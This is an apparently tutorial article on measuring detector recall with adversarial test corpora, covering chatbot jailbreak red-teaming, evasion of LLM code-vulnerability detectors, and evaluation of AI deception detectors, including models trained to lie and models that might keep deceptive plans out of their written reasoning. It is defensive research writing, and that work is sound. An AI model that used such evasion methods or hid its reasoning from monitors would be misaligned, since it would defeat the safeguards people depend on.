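# Measuring what a detector misses: adversarial test corpora and samples of cleared items

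## What recall measures and why a cleared verdict is hard to check

A detector is a procedure that examines items one by one, flags some as having a particular property, and lets the rest through. Spam filters, plagiarism checkers and screening tests for disease are all detectors. A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging an item that lacks the property, or it can miss an item that has it. False alarms tend to be noticed because somebody has to deal with each one, while misses usually go unnoticed among the other items the detector let through.

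Recall is the share of real cases that a detector flags, so it measures how well the detector avoids misses. In medicine it is called sensitivity, a term that the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced in 1947. Recall is easy to define but much harder to estimate for a detector in daily use. The difficulty has little to do with the detector's technology, as three quite different systems illustrate.

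Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to detect misuse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report released with the model, describes a monitor that guards against help with biological weapons. A fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the chatbot's answer falls into a forbidden category. The monitor misses a forbidden answer if the classifier fails to recognise the exchange as biology, because the reasoning model then never sees it, or if the reasoning model wrongly clears it.

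A malware scanner does a similar job for files. It compares each file with patterns from known malicious programs, and some scanners also run the file in isolation and record its behaviour. Malware writers can often get the same scanner and rework their program until it passes.

Change detectors look for updates to a program or a model that altered something important. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta runs on changes to its own code. A language model writes small tests for a proposed change. A test that passes on the old code and fails on the new code reveals a difference in behaviour, and after some filtering the system sends an engineer a short message to ask whether the difference was intentional. If no test fails, the system sends no message. This can happen because the change is sound or because the tests never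 ran the faulty code.

### The two-by-two table

A *case* is an item that has the property the detector looks for, whether or not the detector flags it, and a *benign item* is one that lacks the property. A *cleared item* is anything the detector did not flag, and a *missed case* is a case among the cleared items. Textbooks often use "negatives" for both cleared items and benign items, but the distinction is central here because a cleared item may be a missed case.

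Suppose a detector handles 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are cases. It flags 10,000 items and clears the rest.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 (missed cases) | 1,000 |
| Benign items | 9,200 | 989,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts. They differ mainly in what stands below the line of the fraction.

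| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | cases ÷ all items | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Recall | flagged cases ÷ all cases | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | flagged benign items ÷ all benign items | 9,200 ÷ 999,000 ≈ 0.92% |
| Precision | flagged cases ÷ all flagged items | 800 ÷ 10,000 = 8% |
| Elusion rate | missed cases ÷ all cleared items | 200 ÷ 990,000 ≈ 0.02% |

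The term "elusion" is used in legal document review, where lawyers use software to find documents relevant to a lawsuit. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article from the law firm Hunton, describes the usual check, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents presumed irrelevant. The elusion rate is the fraction of that sample that turns out to be relevant.

Statisticians call the same thing the false omission rate. Some writers call it the false negative rate, which can be confusing because that term normally means the share of *cases* that the detector misses, here 20%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, use it for the share of rule-breaking posts among those still visible on a platform, which corresponds to 0.02% here. Both rates count the same 200 missed cases but divide by different totals,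 so a reader who sees a very low "false negative rate" in a report should check which total was used.

High recall alone doesn't show that a detector is good, since a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms, so a recall figure is only meaningful alongside the false-positive rate or precision at the same threshold. OpenAI set its biology monitor to favour recall and acknowledges that it will therefore sometimes block harmless uses.

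### Why cleared verdicts are almost always correct

A high share of correct cleared verdicts is weak evidence that a detector works when the cases it looks for are rare. In the example, the detector catches four cases in five, and 989,800 of its 990,000 cleared verdicts are correct, or 99.98%. A detector that flagged nothing would catch no cases, but it would clear all 1,000,000 items and be right about 999,000 of them, or 99.9%, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point lower.

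The reason is arithmetic. When cases are rare and the detector flags only a small part of what it handles, the elusion rate is roughly

prevalence × (1 − recall),

which here gives 0.1% × 20% = 0.02%. With a prevalence of 0.1%, everything between a useless detector and a perfect one has to fit between 99.9% and 100% correct. If the detector caught 400 cases instead of 800 and still flagged 10,000 items, its recall would fall by half and its cleared verdicts would still be right 99.94% of the time.

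Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less helpful. The example detector gets 990,600 of its 1,000,000 verdicts right, or 99.06%. The detector that flags nothing scores 99.9%, because it raises none of the 9,200 false alarms. Wei and colleagues raise this problem with a European law, the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. A platform could report high accuracy almost entirely because illegal posts are rare. Wei and colleagues argue for interpreting the term as precision and recall.

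The same thing happens inside Meta's change detector. Most test failures there are false alarms, so Becker and colleagues had several language models judge which failures to discard before a person looked at them. On 600 failures, the judges were right in over 98% of the cases they marked as false alarms. They concede in a footnote that calling every failure a false alarm could also have scored high. They value the roughly 70% reduction in human review, which they believe they achieved without missing any real faults. They may well be right, but the 98% figure is not much evidence for that belief.

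### Why precision is cheap to measure and recall is not

Evaluators measure precision by labeling a random sample of the flagged items. In the example, labeling 500 of the 10,000 flagged items would turn up about 40 cases, enough to place precision between 6% and 10%. Often this takes no extra work, because people have to look at flagged items anyway. Meta's team contacted engineers about 41 suspicious changes, and the engineers confirmed 8 as real faults, a precision of 19.5%. Dismissing a false alarm took them a few minutes at most.

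Labelling can still be contentious. Wei and colleagues call the measurement of precision in content moderation "qualitatively difficult but statistically simple", since reviewers may disagree about whether a post breaks a rule. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, note that engineers sometimes reject a correct warning. They count these rejections as false alarms too, because the warning took up time and achieved nothing. Both disputes are about how to label items the detector has already flagged, so nobody has to search for them.

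Calculating recall requires the number of missed cases, which lie unlabelled among the cleared items. In the example, there is one missed case for every 4,950 cleared items. If the reviewer used the same 500 labels on cleared items, the sample would contain no missed cases about nine times in ten. For the detector that flags nothing, a sample of 500 would contain none about six times in ten, so finding none does little to distinguish the two detectors.

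The usual practice of investigating an item only when its score exceeds a threshold makes this worse. Miller, Vila and colleagues (2018), in *Classifier Performance Estimation with Unbalanced, Partially Labeled Data*, describe an operator who works this way as "blind to the number of missed detections". Checking more flagged items does not solve the problem. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (2023) considers an evaluator with a limited number of human labels who uses a disproportionate share of them on flagged items. The margin of error on precision narrows as that share grows, but the margin on recall is narrowest at an optimal share. Beyond that point, each further label on a flagged item leaves one fewer for the cleared items, where the uncertainty is.

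Recall can only be estimated in both software testing and legal document review. Harman and colleagues state that the recall of software tests "cannot be directly measured", because doing so would take perfect knowledge of how the program ought to behave. Legal reviewers reach the same conclusion about large document collections. e-Discovery Team's *In Legal Search Exact Recall Can Never Be Known* (2014) cites cost, human error and the vagueness of legal relevance, and adds that even unlimited funds would not bring certainty.

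Precision also gets more attention because people who receive false alarms can complain about them. Harman and colleagues observe that too many false alarms can lead engineers to abandon a testing tool, while needlessly low recall is less of a threat to its deployment. They suggest fixing a minimum precision, say 80%, and then reporting the recall that the tool achieves at that level. Meta's 19.5% is far below that, but the company found it tolerable because each false alarm was quick to dismiss. The precision a detector needs seems to depend on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Neither figure measures how many faulty changes went through without a message.

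An example from economics shows what checking only precision can overlook. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines studies in which a language model flags certain job advertisements, here those for remote work, and researchers compare pay between flagged and unflagged ones. Remote jobs that the model misses end up in the comparison group. Removing the false alarms changed the result by less than a hundredth of a log point (a log point is about one percent), so the errors a precision check would find hardly mattered, but the misses did. In groups where remote work was likely, which carried most of the weight in the comparison, up to 26% of the unflagged advertisements were for remote jobs. This elusion rate is more than a thousand times the one in the table above, though much of the gap comes from prevalence. When cases are common, even a good detector leaves many of them among the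 items it clears.

### Two routes to an estimate

An evaluator can get around this problem by collecting or making a set of known cases, running the detector on them and counting how many it flags. This works because recall depends only on how the detector handles cases, so the evaluator can ignore the many benign items in real use. OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on a purpose-built set of difficult prompts and answers, including some that an earlier version had missed, and found recall of 83.8% and precision of 64.7%. For software, the evaluator can plant faults in a program and count how many the tests catch.

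Precision, unlike recall, depends on the proportion of cases in the test set. The detector from the example has a precision of 8% in use. If it kept its recall of 80% and its false-positive rate of 0.92% on a test set made up half of cases and half of benign items, its precision there would be about 99%. OpenAI's 64.7% precision therefore does not directly show how many alarms in ordinary traffic are false. The 83.8% recall does not depend on the proportion of cases, but it holds for prompts that OpenAI chose for their difficulty.

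The other route goes through the cleared items themselves. The evaluator labels a random sample of them, works out the elusion rate and scales it up to the whole cleared pile. Recall is then

flagged cases ÷ (flagged cases + elusion rate × cleared items),

so the calculation also needs the number of cases on the flagged side, which comes from measuring precision. With 800 flagged cases and an elusion rate of 0.02%, it gives 800 ÷ (800 + 200), the 80% of the table. Small errors in the elusion rate matter a great deal here. An estimate of 0.01% would put recall at 89%, and an estimate of 0.04% would put it at 67%.

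The law firm Sidley describes a dispute in a US federal court that depended partly on such a calculation. One party had found two relevant documents in a sample of almost 2,400 that its search had not retrieved, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The special master, who supervised the exchange of documents for the court, multiplied this rate by the roughly 660,000 documents the search had not retrieved and estimated that about 530 of them were relevant. The share of relevant documents missed depends on how many the search had found. If it had found 50,000, it would have missed about 1% of them all, but if it had found only 500, it would have missed more than half.

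Missed cases also surface by accident, through a complaint or a failure in production. These set only a lower limit on the number of misses, and an absence of complaints is weak evidence that there were none. The two deliberate methods are building a set of test cases and randomly sampling cleared items. A built set shows how the detector handles the cases in it, but not which cases occur in use or how often. A random sample comes from actual use, but when cases are rare it seldom contains a missed one, and a few misses are consistent with very different estimates of recall.

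## How an adversarial corpus is built

An adversarial corpus is a labelled collection of cases, at least some of which somebody made or picked because they might evade detection. Most of the work, and most of the ways to go wrong, lie in deciding what goes into it. Builders go through roughly six steps:

1. Define what counts as a case.
2. List the attack families, which are groups of cases that rely on the same way of avoiding detection.
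3. Obtain cases for each family.
4. Check that every altered case is still a case.
5. Add benign items that resemble the cases.
6. Record the family, source and date of each item.

A system that detects change needs before-and-after pairs instead of single items, but the steps are the same.

### Defining a case and listing attack families

Before they see any results, builders need a definition of what the detector should catch that does not depend on the detector's own verdict. Small differences in wording can change the result a lot. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that the AI company Anthropic placed around its chatbot Claude to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the score for detail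 that a model without safeguards would earn. By that definition, nine of the testers' reports succeeded on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the full level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

The definition also has to cover borderline items, such as dubbed videos. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of suspected deepfakes, which are images, video or audio generated or manipulated with AI. A dubbed video in the collection counts as real if only the soundtrack is new, but as fake if AI has also reshaped the speaker's mouth to fit the new words. Confusing the two was a common labelling error even with the rule written down.

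Attack families can be broad, such as changing the surface of an item while leaving its function alone, burying it in harmless material, or using a language or format that the detector handles badly. Builders find families in published research, in the detector's earlier misses and in reports from people who have tried to break it. The corpus should also include plain cases with no evasion, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a poor result comes from the evasion or from a detector that was already weak. The list of families will never be complete, and the measured recall covers only the families on it.

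Each family needs enough cases to estimate its recall separately. If a detector flags 24 of 30 cases, its recall on that family is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. If it flags 160 of 200, recall is still 80%, and the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%.

### Cases collected in the wild

Builders can collect cases that turned up in real use. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, gathered more than 3.2 million files from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. They looked up each file within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later. A file counted as malicious if at least five products with no known ties to one another had flagged it by the second lookup, and as benign if none had. They discarded the rest. They also set apart a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no product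 had flagged at first.

Joyce and colleagues then trained a standard classifier on the ordinary files. On ordinary files from later weeks, it reached a recall of 94.48% at a false-positive rate of 1%. It did much worse on the challenge set, though how much worse depends on the measure. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.997 to 0.57. Part of that fall occurred because malicious files made up half of the ordinary test set but only about 2% of the challenge test, and precision drops when malicious files are rarer.

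The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one, fell only from 0.997 to 0.954. Joyce and colleagues consider this measure misleading here because it does not depend on the proportion of malicious files, and benign files far outnumber them. Even so, the share of pairs of one malicious and one benign file ranked in the wrong order rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%. Neither area gives the detector's recall, which depends on the threshold chosen.

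Wild cases are limited to those that somebody eventually caught. The challenge set contains malware that every product missed for a while. Malware that no product has ever flagged would be labeled benign, so catching it would count as a false alarm. The set excludes files that only one to four products flagged, which may well include some of the hardest.

A set of earlier misses also can't measure a detector's overall recall. Joyce and colleagues built their challenge set from files that all of the antivirus products missed on the day the files arrived, so every product had a recall of zero on the set that day. Suppose that detector A catches 800 of 1,000 cases, and detector B catches 720 of those 800 and another 80 of the 200 that A missed. Both detectors have a recall of 80%, but on a corpus of A's misses, B scores 40% and A scores zero, and on a corpus of B's misses the scores are reversed.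 The first corpus measures B's recall given that A missed the case, which is useful to someone who wants to run B behind A and to hardly anyone else. Part of OpenAI's result for its biology monitor is conditional in the same way, because the test set included earlier misses.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 gathered items that people found suspicious, rather than items that a detector had missed. Most came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service popular with journalists, and from posts that users of the social network X had marked as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven labellers traced items to their original sources where they could and looked for signs of AI manipulation. They marked each item real, fake or unknown, and left out the unknowns. The team's leader relabelled a random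 tenth of the items, and the new labels differed from the originals for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images, mostly over whether an item was unknown.

Freely available detectors did little better than guessing on this material. Their area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5, had been close to 1 on the older academic test sets and fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The recall of one video detector, GenConViT, fell from 99% to 50%. The best commercial detectors had a recall of 77% on video, 84% on audio and 71% on images. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the older academic sets as saturated and gives priority to collections like this one.

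Selection affects this corpus too, because an item entered it only if somebody found it suspicious. That leaves out fakes so convincing that nobody wondered about them. Fakes too crude to need checking are probably scarce as well. The two gaps bias measured recall in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. When no source could settle whether the voice in an audio clip was synthetic, the team labeled it fake only if they heard signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. So a synthetic voice that fooled the commercial detectors could not enter the corpus as a fake by this route. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this and think it likely explains why commercial audio detectors scored so well.

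They also left a file out of a detector's score if the detector could not process it. That is reasonable for comparing models, but an operator whose system lets unreadable files through should count the fakes among them as missed.

### Human red teams

A red team is a group of people who try to break a system at its developer's request. Sharma and colleagues recruited theirs through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten questions. They estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the work (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The testers knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also revise a report once after learning which of their answers had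 passed.

The testers submitted 113 reports, and none showed the guarded model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to, but the cause was a programming error that let some text through after the filter had already flagged it. This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it may have stopped attacks simply because it refused so much.

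Many of the highest-scoring reports succeeded more because of flaws in the grading than flaws in the filter. Very long answers earned points for their length, and some rewritten questions had changed the meaning of the harmful original. Sharma and colleagues conclude that evaluation was the weakest part of their set-up.

When testers find no weakness in a detector, the result depends on their skill and effort as well as on the detector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further red teaming at Anthropic. Testers first tried a version of the earlier design with a threshold that refused only 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations. In 695,000 queries, they found 13 serious weaknesses, four of which worked on every target question. A newer two-stage design held up better in the reward programme, where nobody found a strategy that worked on every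 question (a universal jailbreak). Expert testers outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paper also reports more than 1,700 hours of testing on its final system without a universal jailbreak, but other testers might still find one, as happened after the reward programme.

These results also don't measure recall. Cunningham and colleagues compare systems by serious weaknesses per thousand queries, and one persistent tester can send thousands of variations on a single idea. The counts are small, too. The older design had 13 weaknesses in 695,000 queries and a replacement had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate. If the two were equally robust and weaknesses turned up at random, a split at least this favourable to the replacement would still happen about one time in four.

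Red teams are good at finding families that nobody had listed. But their cases are a skewed sample for measuring recall, because people try what they know, concentrate on whatever earns the reward and may stop once they have been paid. An evaluator can reduce this skew by treating all variations on one idea as one family and keeping failed attempts as well as successes.

### Systematic alterations

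Builders can also take plain cases and alter all of them in the same set of ways. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) did this in *RAID* for detectors of AI-written text. They started with 14,971 human-written documents in eight genres, such as news, recipes and poetry. For each document, they had eleven language models write a counterpart with the same title, under several settings. They then applied eleven kinds of alteration, including changes to spelling, spacing and wording, producing more than six million texts. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human documents and measured how much of the AI text it flagged.

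The same alteration affected detectors differently. One alteration lowered recall from 85.0% to 9.3% for Originality, a commercial detector, but only from 66.5% to 66.2% for its competitor GPTZero. A different alteration lowered one detector's recall by 36 percentage points and raised another's by 23. Dugan and colleagues suspect that some alterations accidentally make a text more like the detector's training data. An evaluator cannot assume that altering a text to evade detection makes it harder to detect.

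A common setting that discourages a language model from repeating itself also lowered recall by up to 38 points, with no attacker involved. A corpus that varied only the attacks would not have shown this drop.

The advantage of systematic alteration is that nobody selects the cases by their outcome. Successful and failed evasions both stay in the corpus, so the share that a detector flags is its recall on that family of alterations. The corpus covers only the alterations that its builders thought to list. RAID assumes an attacker who gets one try and knows nothing about the detector. It also contains every alteration equally often, while real attackers use some more than others, so an average over the whole corpus does not describe any actual mix of attacks.

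### Attackers who optimise against the detector

A more determined attacker uses a detector's answers or its internal workings to guide each change. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) did this to language models that look for security flaws in code, in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*. Such studies usually report an evasion rate, which is easy to mistake for a measure of recall.

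An evasion rate normally covers only the cases that the detector caught before alteration, since there is no point in hiding something the detector already misses. Suppose a detector catches 800 of 1,000 cases, and after alteration it misses 200 of those 800. The evasion rate is 25%. Recall is now 60%, not 75%, because the detector catches only 600 of the 1,000 cases. The 200 cases it never caught count as misses in recall but are left out of the evasion rate.

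In general, recall after alteration is

r × (1 − e) + (1 − r) × g,

where r is recall before alteration, e is the evasion rate and g is the share of initially missed cases that the alteration happens to expose. With r = 80%, e = 25% and g = 0, this gives the 60% above. RAID shows that g can be more than zero. If the alteration exposed a tenth of the missed cases, recall would be 62%. An attacker who can test each item first will leave the already invisible ones alone, so g = 0 is the sensible assumption for that kind of attacker.

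Sun and colleagues report both kinds of figure. They ran each detector on 5,000 flawed functions, then altered the code in five ways. They counted a flaw that the detector had caught as lost if the detector missed it in any of the five altered versions. For the four detectors below, all released in 2024 or 2025, they had tuned the alterations on a different model.

| Detector | Recall before alteration | Caught flaws that survived all five alterations | Recall afterwards |
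|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

Judging by the flaws that survived, GPT-4o looks slightly more robust than StarCoder2, but StarCoder2 still catches twice as many flaws overall. The last column is a harsh measure because it assumes an attacker who tries all five alterations on every flaw.

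When an attacker optimises cases against one detector, they tend to work better against that detector than against others. After Sun and colleagues tuned their alterations on another model, CodeAstra still caught 5% of the cases it had caught before. When they tuned the alterations on CodeAstra itself, it caught only 4 of 3,454 (about 0.1%). Such cases are useful for showing how badly a detector can fail, but they are a poor way to compare detectors unless the attacks are tuned separately against each one. They may also stop working as soon as the operator retrains the detector.

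### Checking that an altered case is still a case

Altering an item can destroy the property that made it a case. Malware may stop running, and a disguised request may become so garbled that no chatbot could answer it. A detector that clears such an item is right, but the evaluator will count it as a miss. Conversely, a system can get credit for stopping attacks that would never have worked.

Anthropic's red-team data show how large this second error can be. Sharma and colleagues sent a random tenth of the testers' prompts to a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% produced a harmful answer. Claude's ordinary safety training lowered this to about 14%, and the filters lowered it to 0.5%. Ordinary safety training would appear to stop 86% of attacks if every prompt were counted as a case, but it stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that worked on the unguarded model. The same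 correction lowers the filters' figure only from 99.5% to about 97%.

For a later automated test, Sharma and colleagues dropped every altered prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unguarded model. The test included 5,681 attempts built from techniques they had kept out of the filters' training. Claude with an improved version of the filters refused over 95% of these, compared with 14% for Claude alone.

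For program code, part of the check can be automated. Sun and colleagues tried to compile altered versions of the 1,434 functions that could be compiled in isolation. Four of the five alterations are designed to leave the working code untouched. After the fifth, 90.9% of the functions still compiled. Code that compiles can still behave differently than before, and they don't claim to have proved that the altered programs behave identically.

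A case can also lose some, but not all, of its harm when it is altered to get past a detector. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the older filters affected the chatbot's abilities. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, so an attacker who gets past the filter that way receives worse help. Builders have to decide how much of the harm must remain for the item to count, which depends on the definition they started with.

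AI-written text is easier in this respect, because the property is the text's origin, which rewording by a machine doesn't change. Dugan and colleagues instead checked by hand whether the alterations were inconspicuous enough for someone to use, and they applied each alteration to only a small part of a text.

### Adding benign items and keeping records

Builders add benign items so they can report a false-positive rate alongside recall. StarCoder2's 99% recall before alteration was measured only on flawed functions, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the model can tell flawed code from sound code. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, the image detector UFD flagged 99.9% of the fakes, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.56, barely better than guessing.

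The benign items should share the surface features of the cases. Otherwise a detector can do well by recognising the topic, the file type or the traces of the alteration. In RAID, the human documents must have gone through the same eleven alterations as the generated ones, because the total of 6,287,820 texts is exactly twelve times the number of unaltered texts, human documents included. Deepfake-Eval-2024 needs no separate matching step, since somebody found its real items suspicious too. The EMBER2024 challenge set contains only malware, so Joyce and colleagues had to take benign files from the ordinary test set, and those files had not been through any comparable selection.

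Matched benign items are meant to make a detector look worse, and they usually do. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary Claude traffic, with a more noticeable increase on harmless chemistry questions.

Finally, builders record where each item came from, including its family, because a few large families can dominate the total. In EMBER2024, 12 of the 6,787 malware families account for 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier to name a file's family. Its recall was 68% averaged over files but 40% averaged over families, because it did much better on the common families. A detector's overall recall can likewise hide weaker results on rare families.

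The date matters because detectors age and attackers change. Joyce and colleagues separately evaluated 2,709 files from 75 families that appeared only after the training period. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90 for these files, compared with 0.57 for the challenge set, although they made up an even smaller share of the files tested. New malware was apparently easier to detect than malware that everyone had already missed. That comparison required dates and sources, which evaluators also need later to keep test cases separate from training data.

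Builders should remove near-duplicates too, or they will count one case many times. Joyce and colleagues did this within each week's files, using a measure of file similarity.

### When nobody is sure what a case is

A labeller with enough time can usually establish whether a file is malware or a deepfake. Some detectors look for properties that are much harder to establish, such as strategic deception, meaning an AI system's attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The label depends on what the system believes and wants, and three things can make a supposed case doubtful.

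*Conditioned behaviour.* Smith and colleagues argue that many test cases resemble an opossum playing dead, which fools predators without any theory of what they think. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the other player will conclude. For example, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model has probably learned to respond to a trigger, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to change what the other party knows or believes and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

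Researchers often get a model to lie by giving it a role in a story. In one item from MASK, a well-known test of honesty in AI models, the model is a secret service agent who must reassure the president after a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience, so it is unclear whether the model was deceiving anyone.

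*Changed beliefs.* Labellers commonly establish what a model believes in one conversation and call it deceptive if it contradicts that belief in another. But the second prompt may have changed the belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. In the MASK stories, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing nearly always brought back its real identity. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answer was honest.

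Doubtful cases can distort measured recall in either direction. Suppose a corpus has 200 supposed cases of deception, of which 150 are real and 50 are role-play. A detector that flags 135 of the real cases and none of the role-play has a true recall of 90%, but its measured recall is 67.5%. A detector that reacts to dramatic stories might flag only 60 of the real cases and all 50 role-plays. Its true recall is 40%, but its measured recall is 55%.

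### Five workarounds for deception

Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around these problems. They think all five are worth pursuing but none is enough alone. Several papers from 2026 also cover these problems.

Evaluators can look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, since a model that says something it believes to be false is easier to produce than one with a hidden plan. They still have to know what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts as falsehood. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) partly addresses these problems. It tests seven models on 720 software tasks, and an automatic judge labels each answer as honest, deceptive, or the result of hallucination or lack of ability. The third label helps keep ordinary mistakes out of the deceptive cases. The researchers chose the judge by comparing three candidate models with human labellers. Agreement with people on what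 looks deceptive is useful, but it can't establish what the model believed. In some tasks the user openly asks for something deceptive, so a model that complies may only be following instructions.

Another way to label examples is to use the model's *written reasoning*. Many models write out their thoughts before they answer, and a written plan to mislead the user is very clear evidence of deception. Smith and colleagues object that this method would count deception as honest if it never appears in the reasoning. A corpus labelled this way measures recall only on deception that models put into words, and a detector could score well just by reading those words. More capable models may need written reasoning less, or learn to keep such plans out of it.

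*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a more careful version of such labels. Its rubric distinguishes deception that a model comes up with from deception that its instructions call for, although the final yes-or-no label counts both as deceptive. The rubric also states that the label "none" means insufficient evidence and does not certify the answer as correct or safe. That is the right way to treat the unlabelled remainder, which EMBER2024 counted as benign.

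Researchers can also *train a model* to hold a certain belief and lie about it. Smith and colleagues were hopeful about this at first. But training changes what a model does and may not change what it believes, so researchers have to check the belief in the same ways as in any other model. This is harder when the model has learned to hide its belief well. *Did you lie?* (2026) addresses this objection by testing lie detectors on trained models whose beliefs the researchers have verified. This seems the most direct answer so far, but it depends on the verification working on a model trained to say something other than what it believes.

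The fourth suggestion is to study behaviour in realistic settings, especially when models act as well as talk, because actions can reveal beliefs. Smith and colleagues reply that real behaviour has many possible explanations, and that current models may not engage in strategic deception in such settings at all. *The Point of No Return* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, putting models into five situations where deception would help them, such as selling a car or bluffing in a game, but never asking them to deceive. Because the researchers know the full state of each situation, a program can assign the labels without human judgement. The role-play problem remains, however, since a model that bluffs in a game of bluffing may only be playing the game.

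*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception tests, notes that strategic deception is harder to measure than false statements because the evaluator must detect a goal. One approach it lists is to vary the incentive to deceive and compare the model's behaviour. This resembles the experiment that separates the poker player from the opossum. Combining it with situations that have mechanical labels would strengthen both.

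Smith and colleagues accept that a detector built on simple, clear examples might still generalise to strategic deception, as has happened elsewhere in machine learning. But they argue that nobody could confirm this, because measuring recall on strategic deception requires a set of confirmed cases, which researchers lack.

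## Test cases for systems that detect change

A change detector compares two versions of something and either flags the pair or clears it with the verdict "no material change". Test cases for change are easier to label than test cases for deception, because builders can make the change themselves. For example, they might delete a tenth of a language model's weights and pair the damaged copy with the original.

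The benign items are also pairs. Some contain a harmless change, such as a reworded instruction or a move to different hardware. Others compare a version with itself. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, two sets of answers from one model rarely match. Comparing the model with itself many times shows how large a difference chance alone produces, and the detector's threshold must be higher than that.

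Builders still have to decide which changes are material. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count anything that systematically alters a model's output, including new hardware, because such changes could spoil research. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for sellers who secretly substitute a cheaper model. They ignore altered sampling settings, which earn the seller nothing extra. The same pair can therefore count as a material change in one corpus and a benign one in another.

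### Recall as a curve

Large changes are easier to detect than small ones, so a recall figure for a change detector means little without the size of the change. Evaluators plant changes of several sizes and report recall for each. Statisticians call recall at a given size of change the *power* of a test, and the false-positive rate on unchanged pairs its *level*.

Suppose a program fails on 2% of its tasks, and an evaluator wants to know whether an update has made it worse. The evaluator runs both versions on n tasks each and compares the failure rates. For 80% power at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

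n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²,

where p is the old failure rate and q the new one. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and level. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 outputs per version. The size of the rise enters as a square, so a rise half as large takes nearly four times as many outputs.

| New failure rate (old rate 2%) | Chance of a flag with 3,800 outputs per version | Outputs per version for 80% power | Time to collect them at 200 a day |
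|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 6% | 315,000 | over 4 years |
| 2.5% | 31% | 13,800 | 69 days |
| 3% | 80% | 3,800 | 19 days |
| 4% | over 99% | 1,140 | 6 days |

The last column matters because a change causes harm while the evaluator is still collecting outputs. A useful report therefore gives both recall and delay, for example as the share of one-point rises that the detector flags within three weeks.

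### Changes split into small steps

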